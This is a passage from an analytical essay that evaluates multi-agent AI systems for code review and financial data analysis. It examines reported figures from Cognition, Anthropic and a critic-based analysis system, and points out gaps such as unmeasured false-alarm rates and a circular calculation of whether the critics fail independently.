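Software teams usually have tests, but a program can pass them and still be incorrect, so a reviewer has to look for faults that the tests don't cover. According to ZenML, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes) that Devin writes, about 58 per cent of them severe. The agent starts with only the changes and rereads whatever code it needs. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

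Cognition attributes the reviewer's success to its short context. After hours of work, Devin's context contains old commands, abandoned ideas and a lot of code, which can distract it. In Song's experiment, a new session was hardly better than the original one, but the texts were much shorter than a long programming job, so both results could be right. We cannot judge the reviewer's accuracy from two reported bugs per pull request without knowing its false-alarm rate.

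Anthropic's Code Review sends several specialised agents through each pull request and then tries to verify their findings. *Anthropic Code Review Dispatches Agent Teams to Catch the Bugs* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. The agents found something in 84 per cent of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31 per cent of those under 50 lines. Human engineers make the final decision, and they disagreed with less than 1 per cent of the findings.

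That is a very low rate of disagreement, especially compared with Song's study, where about seven in ten findings matched no planted error. Verification may have removed many false alarms, but busy engineers may also ignore a doubtful comment without disputing it. The rate also excludes bugs that the agents missed. The rise from 16 to 54 per cent compares the new system with the company's earlier reviews, so it doesn't show whether one agent with the same budget would have found as much.

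### Data analysis with critics

The financial analysis system built by Vijayaraghavan and colleagues provides more detail about what its critics did in use. They studied 522 customer sessions.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics accepted the first attempt | 130 |
| Passed after objections from the code critic | 337 |
| Passed after objections from the chart critic | 7 |
| Passed after objections from the final critic | 7 |
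| User rejected the result | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues conclude that the critics reduced the error rate from 75 to 7.9 per cent. But the first figure is the share of sessions that needed a critic's intervention, and it would include any false alarms, which they could not measure. If 100 of the 351 rescued sessions had needed no correction, the original error rate would have been 56 per cent.

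The second figure counts only results that users rejected, and users can miss errors too. Many participants in the study by Park, Deng and colleagues did not notice when reasoning left out an important step. Some of the errors the code critic found were syntax errors, which a single agent would often discover by running its own program.

The paper multiplies three rates to estimate how often an error should escape every critic, and notes that the answer matches the observed 7.9 per cent. However, the rates come from the same sessions. The calculation is

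392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522,

which gives the observed rate however closely the critics' mistakes are related. It therefore provides no evidence that the critics fail independently.

A small number of difficult jobs, the 109 sessions with six or more extra attempts, used 68 per cent of the credits spent on retries. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues write that some of the results users rejected involved problems such as ambiguous requests and matters of taste, which another critic could not settle without more information from the user.

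A company with this many sessions could randomly assign half of them to a single agent with the same credits and the ability to run code, and estimate the difference in rejection rates to within about 5 percentage points. Experts could check a sample of the accepted results for errors that users missed.

### Speed, context and division of labour

The reports mostly match the controlled tests on which jobs suit a team. Teams suit broad searches and large projects with separable parts, while closely connected changes to a program are harder to divide. But a company can have good reasons to use a team even if the agents judge no better together than one would alone.

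One reason to run many agents is time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need almost two years to write the six billion tokens used for the Fermat proof. It might need fewer tokens, because it would not have to coordinate with others. About two in five theorem statements in the team's proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. Still, getting a result in 11 days requires running many agents at once, even if they waste some of their work. Anthropic also cites time as a reason to run several copies of its coding agent, since one session can do only one thing at a time.

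The limited context of a single agent is another reason. Subagents in the research system can read far more than would fit in the lead agent's context, and Cognition's reviewer starts without the context built up during the original job. If the reviewer is better because its context is shorter, the gain does not depend on a different model or an opposing role. A second copy of the same model can provide the same gain, and the original agent might too if it saved its instructions, cleared the rest of its context and read the code again.
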